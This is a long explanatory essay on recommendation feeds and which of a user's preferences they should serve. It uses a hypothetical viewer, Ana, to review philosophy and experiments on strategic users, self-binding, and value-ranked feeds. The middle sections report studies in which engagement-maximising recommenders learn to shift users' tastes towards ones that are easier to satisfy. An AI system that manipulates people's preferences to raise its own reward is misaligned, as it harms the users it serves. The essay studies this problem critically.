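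However, the platform's records now show that Ana never watches comedy, which is true only under the current algorithm. Engineers who used these records to predict how she would respond to a different algorithm could be badly mistaken. Cen and colleagues show that even a richer set of user models, normally an improvement, can lower the platform's payoff when users are strategic. Their preferred solution is to give users less reason to pretend, for instance by offering several algorithms to choose from. Ana could then pick a quieter feed for the evening without pretending to dislike comedy.

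### What people do when they know the feed is learning

All these models assume that users adapt to the algorithm. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this assumption with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them. The player chose the songs at random throughout, so any difference between groups had to come from what the researchers had told each group.

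Half the participants expected personalised recommendations at the end. The others believed the study was about the general public's taste in music. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave a third no such information.

People who thought that likes and dislikes counted used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who thought that listening time counted. The group with no information fell in between. Expecting recommendations led participants to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip three more songs within the first five seconds, and spend less time on each song. They apparently gave up some listening pleasure to provide more feedback, much as a far-sighted user does in the steering game. The increase in likes and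 dislikes was 4.7 among people who often used music services and 1.5 among those who rarely did, which fits the idea that steering appeals most to people who expect to benefit from it for longer.

Two of the changes in behaviour are hard to explain solely by participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Those who were told about listening time gave fewer likes, though their instructions never mentioned likes, and those who expected recommendations used the pause and rewind controls more, though nobody had mentioned those controls.

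People who believed that listening time counted did not significantly change their average listening time. Their times varied somewhat more from song to song, as they would if people were lingering on favourites and cutting others short, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People readily changed how they used the buttons, but there is much less evidence that they can steer a feed through how long they watch or listen. This matters for Ana because her feed mostly measures that time.

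Surveys suggest that steering is common outside the laboratory. Haupt and colleagues surveyed 100 American TikTok users, and nearly 60 per cent said they tried to shape their feed. One liked animal videos and comedy to lighten the feed whenever it became too dark. About 30 per cent said they would behave differently in a private mode, some because they avoided clips they liked for fear of clogging their feed. The sample was older than TikTok's typical audience. In the music study, about 47 per cent of participants described steering on their own platforms, but that figure is rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the written answers in ten separate sessions, and the results varied widely.

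None of this shows that steering works. The music player's song selection never depended on anyone's behaviour, and Cen and colleagues leave to future research whether users benefit from trying to steer.

### Where Ana departs from the model

In Shirali's game, System 2 always decides whether to engage. This overstates the control users have over a feed that starts the next clip automatically. One TikTok user, who understood that the algorithm counted viewing as approval, told Haupt and colleagues about a kind of video that kept appearing: "I almost always get sucked into watching them."

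With only two items, refusing *a* means asking for *b*. With more items, a refusal is ambiguous, so if Ana refuses a game clip, she might get pottery, celebrity gossip or a different game. Users have to guess what the system will infer, and their guesses can be crude. When Haupt and colleagues asked what people would watch in order to see less make-up content, most chose American football in one scenario and weightlifting in another. More than half of the respondents explained such choices by referring to which content is traditionally for men and which for women.

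The model also holds a user's interests fixed during a session. Ana may want a laugh at nine o'clock and something calm at half past ten, but an algorithm that had settled on her type at nine would not revise it. Her type can change between sessions, but each session starts from the same default, so she has to refuse again every night. On a short visit, refusing would not be worth it, because four game clips at 0.8 each bring her 3.2, while one refusal and three calm clips bring her 3. A real feed retains more information between sessions, which would help Ana once it had learned her new taste, but until then keeps recommendations closer to her old one.

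A single refusal is enough to make the algorithm switch only because it already knows how each type behaves. Shirali justifies this assumption by the amount of data platforms collect, which is reasonable for long-established habits. But Ana's new habit is only a few days old, and skips are ambiguous. If the algorithm needed ten refusals in a row before it switched, the critical horizons would rise from 5 and 20 steps to about 45 and 195.

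Other users can also help. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, model a recommender that infers each person's tastes partly from other people's behaviour and overlooks those of a minority. Users in the majority can correct this by deliberately engaging with a niche item, as long as they do it enough to have an effect but not so much that the system misclassifies them as part of the minority. In a simulation using data from the book site Goodreads, this strategy improved recommendations for the targeted niche readers with very little loss of overall accuracy. Of 100 platform users the researchers surveyed, 32 had engaged with or avoided content in order to influence other people's feeds. A campaign like this could make calm clips easier for Ana to find. It would also increase engagement, so Fedorova and colleagues conclude that a platform paid by engagement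 would benefit.

The game does not include her time goal. Her reward does not depend on when she stops, so the best outcome available to her is an unbroken supply of calm clips. Making "stop for the night" item *b* would fail here as it did in her feed's ranking formula, because stopping earns no engagement. The button would not help either, because *k* would be zero and the button's cost would have to be less than *k* × r(a), which would also be zero.

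## Arguments about which of a user's preferences should count

Suppose Ana does manage to tell the platform what she wants. At 8 am she types into a settings box that she wants no game clips, and nothing at all after 11 pm. At 1 am that night she is watching game clips. When asked on screen whether she wants to stop, she taps "Keep playing". The platform has recorded her settings, her viewing and her tap, and its engineers still have to decide which of these the feed should follow.

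| Rule | What the feed does next |
|---|---|
| Follow present behaviour | It plays another game clip. |
| Follow the latest statement | It plays another, because the tap is newer than the note. Without the tap, it would stop. |
| Follow what she would endorse on reflection | It stops, if the platform judges that a rested Ana would want it to. |
| Honour an earlier self-binding request | It stops whatever she taps, provided she asked for this in the morning. |

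A self-binding request is an instruction to disregard one's own later instructions. Ana's note isn't one, because it doesn't include something like "even if I ask".

### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt's essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) offers a way to describe Ana's state at one in the morning. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt is most interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to move her to act.

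Frankfurt illustrates this with three drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but doesn't want the craving to move him to act. The willing addict is content to be moved by it. The wanton has cravings but no view about which should move him, and in Frankfurt's words he "does not care about his will" (quoted in *Frankfurt's Theory*, Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi). On this account, a person's will is free when it is the will she wants to have. According to course notes from Pomona College, both the unwilling addict and the wanton fail this test, the wanton because he has no second-order volitions for his will to match. Rostbøll, a political theorist, explains that the theory lets the unwilling addict say that the force moving him is not his own.

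At one in the morning, Ana might be watching against her own wishes, happily making an exception, or giving it no thought. The viewing record is the same in each case, so a feed based on behaviour treats all three alike.

Frankfurt's distinction shows what the record leaves out, but it doesn't prove that the second-order desire is the wiser one. Ana can pick up a second-order desire as thoughtlessly as any other. She might want to stop enjoying game clips only because a friend sneered at them.

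### The case for following what she does

An engineer would have some good arguments for continuing to recommend clips to users who say they want lectures. Users can say this without giving up the hour it takes to watch one. They may say it because they would like to be the sort of person who watches lectures, or because they think the questioner would approve. Their answers also depend on how the question is asked. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people express different preferences when they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

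Entertainment also has value. Ana enjoyed her two years of comedy and game clips, and an hour of laughing after a bad day may be worth some lost sleep. A platform that overrides an adult's choice for her own good is paternalistic. It may also misjudge what is good for her, since it has little information about her life outside the app.

The power to second-guess users can also be abused. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon want recommenders to serve a user's "extrapolated volition", what she would want with more information and more time to deliberate. They concede that a company able to optimise for people's long-term goals could also become deeply involved in their lives and use the same techniques to make more addictive products.

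One reply is that behaviour is not the same as desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who stutters. If a desire were just a tendency to act in a certain way, she would desire to stutter. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result showing that even an observer who favours simple explanations of a person's behaviour cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that the person systematically acts against their own preferences.

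The value of entertainment is a reason to keep comedy available to Ana, but it doesn't show that she is wrong about her bedtime. The charge of paternalism depends on whose judgement the platform acts on. If it stops at 11 pm because Ana told it to, it favours one of her choices over another, and playing the next clip would favour the other. The charge is much stronger against a platform that stops because it has guessed what a wiser Ana would want. Experiments can show how often people's choices differ from their stated preferences, but not which should take priority.

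### Why a change is harder than a misreading

If a platform is wrong about what a user wants, better evidence would help. But when the user's preferences change, the platform can be right about both the old and the new ones and still not know which to serve.

Some changes in preference are easier to handle than others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and deliberate choice as ways preferences change. If Ana wants fewer late nights because she has learned that they make her miserable, the platform can aim at her informed preferences, which are what she would want if she knew the relevant facts. Her earlier self would have agreed, had she known. But if Ana has simply come to care less about being amused, neither her earlier nor her present self is better informed.

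Other reversals involve no new information and no lasting change. Kanwal and Tran describe present bias, the tendency to plan to wait for something better but then prefer the immediate reward when it comes within reach. Present bias might fully explain why Ana's preference changes between breakfast and bedtime, in which case a feed that followed her latest preference would change its policy twice a day.

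In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Richard Pettigrew gives the most developed answer for lasting changes in values. He rejects the ideas that a person's real values never change and that one set of values is the true one, and argues for a weighted average of the values of one's past, present and future selves. In a later, shorter piece, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes his own decision about whether to adopt a child, in which he treated himself as a collective whose members disagreed.

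To apply the method to Ana with invented numbers, suppose that at one in the morning she values another hour of clips at 8 and an hour's sleep at 2. Later that morning, and again the next morning, she values the clips at 1 and the sleep at 9. If the three sets of values have equal weight, the clips average 3.3 and sleep averages 6.7, so the feed should stop. The result would change only if her values at one in the morning had more than 57 per cent of the total weight.

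The hard part of averaging is choosing the weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that adding up momentary selves ignores the practical unity that makes someone a single person. This objection is especially strong here, because a woman who is tempted at night and sorry in the morning looks more like one person with a familiar problem than like several people with competing preferences. Averaging suits the change in Ana's preferences over two years better than the change within a single day.

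### Binding a later self

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) considers self-binding in terms of personal identity. He describes a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a great estate and intends to give it to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to revoke it. In middle age, he does ask. She may feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that this older man cannot release her from it.

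If Ana had written "even if I ask", her platform would be in the same position as the Russian's wife. But the comparison gives the morning note less support than it might seem to, because the Russian foresaw a corruption of his ideals over decades, whereas Ana foresees only that she will be tired. She will hold her morning view again in seven hours, which makes refusing her easier to justify tonight but harder to justify permanently.

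One reason to keep any such arrangement revocable is that users may want to change their goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and treats being unable to change one's goals as a way of losing control. A feed that ignores Ana's 11 pm limit keeps her from achieving her goal, but if it held her to that limit permanently, she could not replace it with a new one.

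### A model in which the system can change the user

The feed may itself have helped to bring about the preference it is serving. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model for such cases, which they call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. It has five parts:

- a set of states the world can be in;
- a set of "cognitive states", each written θ, covering the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions;
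- a set of actions the system can take;
- the probabilities with which each action changes the world and the person;
- a separate reward function for each θ, which scores every step as a person in that cognitive state would.

The standard model has one reward function. If there are several, there may be no policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is best under all of them. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous.

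Here is an invented version for Ana. Each night the feed shows either calm clips or game clips, and a single night of game clips brings her old taste back for good. Her new taste scores a calm night at 4 and a game night at −3. Her old taste scores them at 2 and 10. Over 30 nights the totals are:

| What the feed shows | Judged by her new taste | Judged by her old taste | Judged each night by the taste she then has |
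|---|---|---|---|
| Calm clips | 120 | 60 | 120 |
| Game clips | −90 | 300 | 287 |

The last column shows what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a total over many steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained this way are in effect maximising real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Game clips easily score highest on this measure because, although Ana dislikes them on the first night, the feed changes her preferences so that she likes them on the other 29.

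Judging everything by her final taste is worse, because then even her objection on the first night doesn't count. Judging by her initial taste protects her here, but only because the model starts after her change of mind. If the platform had fixed its objective two years earlier, the best policy by that objective would have been to keep her on game clips and to win her back to them if she ever lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also adapt an example from Parfit in which initial tastes lead to misery. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that judged by his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

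Planning over a shorter period sometimes helps. In Ana's example, a system that planned two nights ahead would show calm clips, which score 8 to the game clips' 7. If it planned three nights ahead, it would show game clips, which score 17 to the calm clips' 12. But some harmful choices score well only over a short period. Clickbait gets a click today but reduces trust later, and avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning periods.

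Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The most cautious, one of their own, requires a policy to score at least as high as doing nothing on every reward function. If showing no feed scores zero, 30 calm nights pass this test and 30 game nights fail. Any mixture with up to 17 game nights also passes, and the test gives no basis for choosing among the passing feeds. If each version of Ana disliked the other's clips ten times as much as she liked her own, the only acceptable option would be to show no feed.

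"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" finds that every objective it examines either encourages influence the user may not want or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. Designers therefore have to choose. They can have the system act only in ways the user would endorse under all the preferences they have or might come to have, at the risk of doing very little, or they can make a contestable judgement about which influences are acceptable. Inferring users' preferences more accurately would not remove this choice, because the analysis already assumes that the designer knows them all exactly.

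### Feeds that gain by shifting tastes

The case of Ana's 30 nights assumes that game clips can restore her old taste. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated how a recommender might come to exploit such an effect. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more material for them or because people who hold them choose more predictably. A system that maximises engagement over a long period therefore has an incentive to move users towards those tastes, even without an instruction to do so.

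In the simulation, users' tastes gradually moved towards those they expected the feed to satisfy. A recommender that maximised only immediate engagement scored 5.71 on average, while one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-run engagement scored 7.49. But when the researchers valued the same choices by the users' original tastes, the first recommender scored 1.99 and the second scored −0.08.

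The researchers then gave the far-sighted system credit for choices that would also have suited the users' original tastes, or the tastes they would have developed with a feed that chose at random. The random feed stood in for having no recommender. Engagement fell by 30 per cent to 5.28, while value by original tastes rose to 6.21. That fall in engagement would be a large loss for a commercial platform. Staying close to the original tastes is also not always good for the user, since a feed that had favoured Ana's original taste would have hindered the change she now wants.

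All the users were simulated, and the researchers deliberately chose conditions in which the system would act on its incentive to manipulate them. They say nobody has yet measured how much of this manipulation happens in practice. The simulation does suggest that Ana's feed has an incentive to steer her back towards game clips, because it has adapted to that preference over two years and she watches for longer when she holds it.

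Asking Ana afterwards would not settle whether the influence was acceptable. If the feed draws her back and she says a month later that she is happy, she may approve because the feed changed her priorities. Pettigrew discusses the same problem for nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented. A common test of a nudge is whether people approve of it afterwards, but some nudges lead to experiences that change people's values, and people then approve only because their values have changed.

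### Real change, noise and lag

A platform has to establish that a user's preference has changed before deciding whether the new one should prevail. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how consistent people are about a much weightier matter, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these recurred, twice per session. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

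Some participants seemed to have simplified how they decided, for instance by considering fewer facts about the patients. Others varied with no clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue or inattention, but that it cannot distinguish the two using only a record of choices.

A rough calculation shows why one answer that contradicts a user's earlier preference is weak evidence of a lasting change. Suppose that 5 per cent of users have changed their minds, that they say so 85 per cent of the time, and that the rest say so by mistake 15 per cent of the time. After one such answer, the probability of a real change is 23 per cent. After three on separate occasions, it is about 91 per cent. This assumes that the errors are independent, but three taps on "Keep playing" at one in the morning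 may all result from tiredness, so the platform would learn more by asking at different hours.

Waiting for certainty also has a drawback. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model people whose AI assistants act on an estimate of their past values. At each step, a person's values move towards what suits her circumstances, and the assistant pulls them back towards its estimate, which is slowly catching up with her current values.

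Suppose Ana moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards her new goal at each step. On her own, she covers 90 per cent of the distance in 22 steps. If a system also pulls her 30 per cent of the way back towards its estimate of her at each step, and corrects that estimate by 5 per cent of the gap between it and her actual position, she needs 181 steps. If it corrects the estimate by half the gap each time, she needs 37. These values are invented, and the model describes a society of assistant users rather than viewers of a feed, but the mechanism fits any system that shapes people while learning from them.

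A platform that updates quickly will mistake a user's bad night for a lasting change in her priorities, and one that updates slowly will keep serving her old priorities after they have changed. Tomašev and colleagues favour systems that adapt, but they also warn of a "trust trap", in which a person and her assistant agree so well that she keeps relying on it even when her views and its advice no longer fit her circumstances.

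Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should govern how a system shapes people's preferences, instead of only trying to satisfy the preferences people have. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values. They ask whether a person's preferences develop in a way that is coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed by her on reflection, and whether she keeps her options open. A feed could fail Ana on these criteria even if she enjoyed every clip. Deciding who applies the criteria is difficult, because a company with a mandate to keep her preferences coherent could treat any inconvenient change of mind as incoherence.

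Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue instead that an assistant to a particular person should meet the standards of its role. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what the person wants, gives her values priority over passing requests when they conflict, and lets those values grow without manipulating them. Such an assistant would probably remind Ana of her note before playing anything. Whether a feed has that role is open to dispute. A platform could claim to be more like a television channel, which has no duty to send its viewers to bed. That claim is harder to make once the platform has asked for Ana's goals, because a channel doesn't ask its viewers when they want to stop watching.

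### When a revised goal should prevail

There is a good case for following Ana's morning goal if she formed it when rested, knowing how late nights harm her and what she would miss. The case is stronger if she repeats the goal on different days and at different hours, and weaker if the feed helped to produce it, especially if the change also makes the platform money. The platform should therefore require more evidence to conclude that Ana has gone back to game clips than it required to conclude that she had given them up.

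She must also be able to revise the goal again, and a delay can make this compatible with self-binding. The platform could apply a stricter limit at once and a looser one from the next morning. Her tap at five past one would not lift the limit that night, but the limit would go in the morning if she still wanted it gone. Her content goal needs even less force, because the feed can stop recommending game clips but leave them in search, where she can find one whenever she wants it enough to look.

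These conditions do not cover everyone. A user with insomnia who has a rule against late-night viewing may find at one in the morning that she can't sleep anyway and that a funny clip comforts her. She didn't foresee this when she made the rule, and a good friend would ignore it. In other cases, the user's considered goal is the dangerous one. Someone with an eating disorder might calmly ask for more dieting videos every morning, then watch videos about recovery at night. Carroll and colleagues raise a similar worry about a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. For the user with the eating disorder, night-time behaviour may be the better guide, but to conclude this the platform has to judge the content of her goal as well as how she arrived at it.

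People also give up goals because the options they find for pursuing them are poor. If Ana looks for pottery lessons for a month, finds only dull ones and drifts back to game clips, she may sincerely say that she has changed her mind. To know how much weight to give her statement, the platform would have to know what she would have said after a month of good lessons.

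## Surveys and experiments on what people watch and what they value

The philosophical arguments assume that someone like Ana can value one thing and watch another. Researchers have tried to measure that gap. They have also tested two claims often confused with it: that people would be more pleased with different content, and that different content or less use would improve their mental health. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, Ana might sincerely value calm clips but find them dull to watch and sleep no better after watching them.

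### Personal values and the feed on X

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared people's values with what X showed them. They recruited 715 Americans who were using X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow, and their "For You" feed, which X's algorithm fills.

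The researchers compared people with posts using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. The theory arranges 19 values, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure, in a circle so that neighbouring values share a motivation and opposite ones conflict.

Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, while posts that the algorithm promoted tended to go against them. In an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation, three of the researchers say the algorithm was most likely to promote posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and most likely to demote posts about looking after people, being dependable and protecting nature. The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans.

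Replies seem to be the cause. People mostly responded to posts by liking them, and the posts they liked generally fitted their values, but their replies were often objections. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but they had an outsized influence on what the algorithm showed next. In the weights X published almost two years later, a predicted reply still counted ten times as much as a predicted like.

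Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes further and reports that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The researchers' own article doesn't support that, since it describes plenty of engagement with posts people agree with. The difference matters because a badly weighted signal is much easier to correct than a general conflict between behaviour and values. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, told critics that the company had already made such a correction. It multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for friends' posts, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

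Epstein's study was observational, and the "Following" feed is an imperfect record of what people choose. Nature Asia (2026) describes an experiment by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues in which people assigned to X's algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching people from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one had little effect on whom they followed. If X's algorithm had already influenced whom Epstein's participants followed, comparing their two feeds could understate the algorithm's effect.

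Little of this applies directly to Ana. She doesn't respond to game clips by arguing, her feed depends mainly on watch time, and her wish to be asleep by midnight isn't one of Schwartz's 19 values.

### Feeds ranked by users' own values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested whether users would notice if a platform ranked posts by their values. GPT-4o, a language model, scored every post from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values. A post's total was a weighted sum, as in X's own formula, but with a weight between −1 and 1 for each of the user's values. If Ana gave caring a weight of 1 and pleasure a weight of −0.5, a post with 4 for caring and 2 for pleasure would total 3. A comedy clip with 6 for pleasure and 0 for everything else would total −3.

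In the first experiment, 141 American users of X filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. They then compared two unlabelled feeds of twenty posts, both drawn from their own "For You" pages. One was in X's order and the other ranked posts by a single value the person held strongly. Participants correctly identified the value-ranked feed 76 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The rate was 90 per cent for caring, 62 per cent for freedom of action, and no better than chance for "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting other people.

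The second experiment let 250 people set the weights with sliders. Those who moved one slider later recognised their feed 73 per cent of the time. Those who moved more than one did so about 62 per cent of the time, with little further decline as the number of sliders increased.

Forty-seven of these people could move all 19 sliders, and the order of posts in their feeds had almost no relation to X's order. The similarity between the two orders averaged 0.06, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking does not reflect the values users want to see. The 0.06 figure only covers the order of posts X had already selected for each person, so X's selection might still reflect some of those values.

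Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that X's own feeds most strongly expressed pleasure and novelty, while Epstein and colleagues found that X promotes tradition and rules. These findings can both be true because the first study measured how much of each value a feed contained, and the second measured which values gained from the algorithm's choices. Entertaining posts could fill a feed without any boost from the algorithm if there are enough of them. The two studies agree about caring for others, which X tended to demote and which users increased when they built their own feeds.

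People's values are also a rough guide to what they want in their feeds. The correlation between their questionnaire answers and their slider settings averaged only 0.39. A devout person, for example, may value tradition highly but open X for football. A platform that inferred Ana's ideal feed from a values questionnaire would therefore get a lot wrong. These experiments tested only whether people could recognise their new feeds, not whether they liked them better.

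### Do people want the posts that engagement ranking picks?

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They collected the first ten posts that the algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the posts in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to be shown posts like it.

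The researchers report differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The algorithm's posts expressed more anger than the chronological ones (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24). People felt worse about the other side after reading them (0.17).

Even so, readers wanted the algorithm's posts slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, though for political posts they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's posts made readers a little happier as well as angrier.

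This is weak support for the claim that different content would please people more. Averaged over all topics, engagement ranking satisfied stated preferences better than no ranking. But the advantage was tiny for a system with so much data on each user, and Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the service. It was apparently much better at keeping people there than at finding posts they said they wanted.

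Ana's clips aren't political, so the clearest sign of dissatisfaction in this study doesn't apply to her. She might well say yes to a game clip if a survey asked about it right then. Milli and colleagues consider survey answers more reflective than clicks, but their participants answered questions about some twenty posts in a row, and fatigue may have affected the later answers. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study captured their feeds at a single moment.

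### The echo-chamber objection

A feed that follows people's stated preferences might shut out views they dislike. Milli and colleagues tested this by building a third feed from the roughly twenty posts each person had rated. They scored a post 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if the person didn't want it. The feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring posts.

Posts in this feed expressed more happiness, less anger and less partisanship than posts in the algorithm's feed. But the feed was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer posts from the reader's political opponents. It had fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side. Readers' feelings about their opponents did not improve significantly. Epstein has the same worry about ranking by values, telling 404 Media that feeds in which everything matches the user's values would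 be "a very scary and dark reality".

The objection is serious, but the test was harsh. The pool contained only about twenty posts, and engagement ranking had chosen half of them, so there may have been few civil posts from opponents to promote. A platform has far more posts to choose from. Milli and colleagues also tried a variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile posts. Ties are frequent with only three possible scores, so the rule often applied. It greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without giving people more posts from their own side.

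In a trial published in *Nature* in May, researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans on the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks (Northwestern University, 2026). Diversifying the feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. A designer could therefore follow stated preferences and treat variety as a separate aim.

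It is less clear that reflection makes people more open to opponents. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by engagement gave people more content from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preferences did. One explanation is that people favour their own race or religion mostly on impulse but favour their own party deliberately. If so, asking partisans to think harder about their feeds won't lead them to choose more content from the other party.

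Narrowing would harm Ana less. A month of nothing but pottery would be monotonous, and she would lose some comedy she still likes, but it would hardly polarise her.

### Recommending what people wish they wanted

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment closest to Ana's content goal, reported in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They distinguish how much someone wants to read an article (her actual preference) from how much she would ideally want to read it (her ideal preference).

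First, 898 people rated 52 posts linking to news articles. They gave their actual and ideal preferences for each article and said how likely they were to read it now or save it for later. The researchers used these answers to train models that could predict a new person's preferences of both kinds for ten of the articles from her read-now and save-for-later ratings of the other 42.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 articles. The system then recommended one of the remaining ten: the article it predicted they would actually want most, the one it predicted they would ideally want most, or one at random. Both kinds of personalised recommendation did better than random ones on every measure. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models chose different articles. Scores are on a seven-point scale, except in the first and last rows.

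| Response | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

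People enjoyed the ideal-preference system's article less than the actual-preference system's, but thought it did them more good. Both could be true because the ideal-preference system was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual-preference system was more likely to recommend a celebrity paternity scandal. People who think the purpose of a feed is enjoyment can cite this experiment as readily as people who don't.

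The experiment also suggests that many people have no conflict between their actual and ideal preferences. For about half of the 898 people in the training sample, the two models chose the same article, even though the researchers had picked the ten candidates for their large gaps between the two preferences. For the other half, on a 100-point scale, the ideal-preference model's choice scored about 15 points higher on ideal preference than the other model's choice and only about 4 points lower on actual preference.

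But Ana would have to watch the calm clip to benefit from it, and a feed can't make her. Khambatta and colleagues made everyone read the recommended article, including the 60 per cent who had turned down the ideal one. This avoided comparing the opinions of different kinds of readers, and the main results held for willing and unwilling readers alike. People who declined also knew they would get a random article instead, whereas Ana can swipe to something tailored to her.

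The experiment lasted one sitting, with one article per person, and readers judged immediately whether they were "better off". Some may have rated finance tips highly because they thought they should. The researchers didn't follow up to see whether readers were still glad a week later or whether their mood had improved. One result is somewhat encouraging for Ana. Among people who would have turned the article down, those who had to read an ideal choice were a little more inclined to read similar articles in future than those who had to read an actual-preference choice. The researchers hadn't predicted this, so it needs a separate test.

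### How much use is unwanted

Ana's time goal calls for a different kind of experiment. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song set out to measure how much social media use comes from failures of self-control. They return to the results in a 2026 policy brief, *Digital addiction*.

They use "addiction" in an economic sense with two parts. Habit formation means using something now makes a person use it more later. A self-control problem means she uses it more than she planned to. The experiment had a separate treatment for each.

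In 2020 researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements. An Android app measured the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To test for habit formation, the researchers paid some of them $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group's use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

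To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave some participants a tool for setting a daily limit on each app. Any change to a limit took effect the next day. Using the tool was optional and unpaid, but 89 per cent used it, and app use across the group given the tool fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they expected to stop when they meant to.

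The next-day rule works much like the overnight delay that would suit Ana. The researchers also varied whether participants could extend a limit once they reached it. Some could extend it immediately, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others couldn't extend it at all. The reasoning behind the delay was that if temptation passes quickly, a user who has to wait will make a decision closer to what she really prefers. She could still get back in if she had an emergency or her plans changed.

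The researchers fitted an economic model to the results of both treatments and estimated that people would use the apps 31 per cent less, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no self-control problems. Like the session model, the estimate assumes that what people want in advance is what they really want.

It is also more than twice the 22 minutes that the limits saved. Participants consistently underestimated how much they would use their phones, so they may have set their limits too generously.

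The effect varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than an hour for about a third, including 13 per cent for whom they added more than 100 minutes. Ana, who overruns by 90 minutes a day, is well above average, but cases like hers are not rare.

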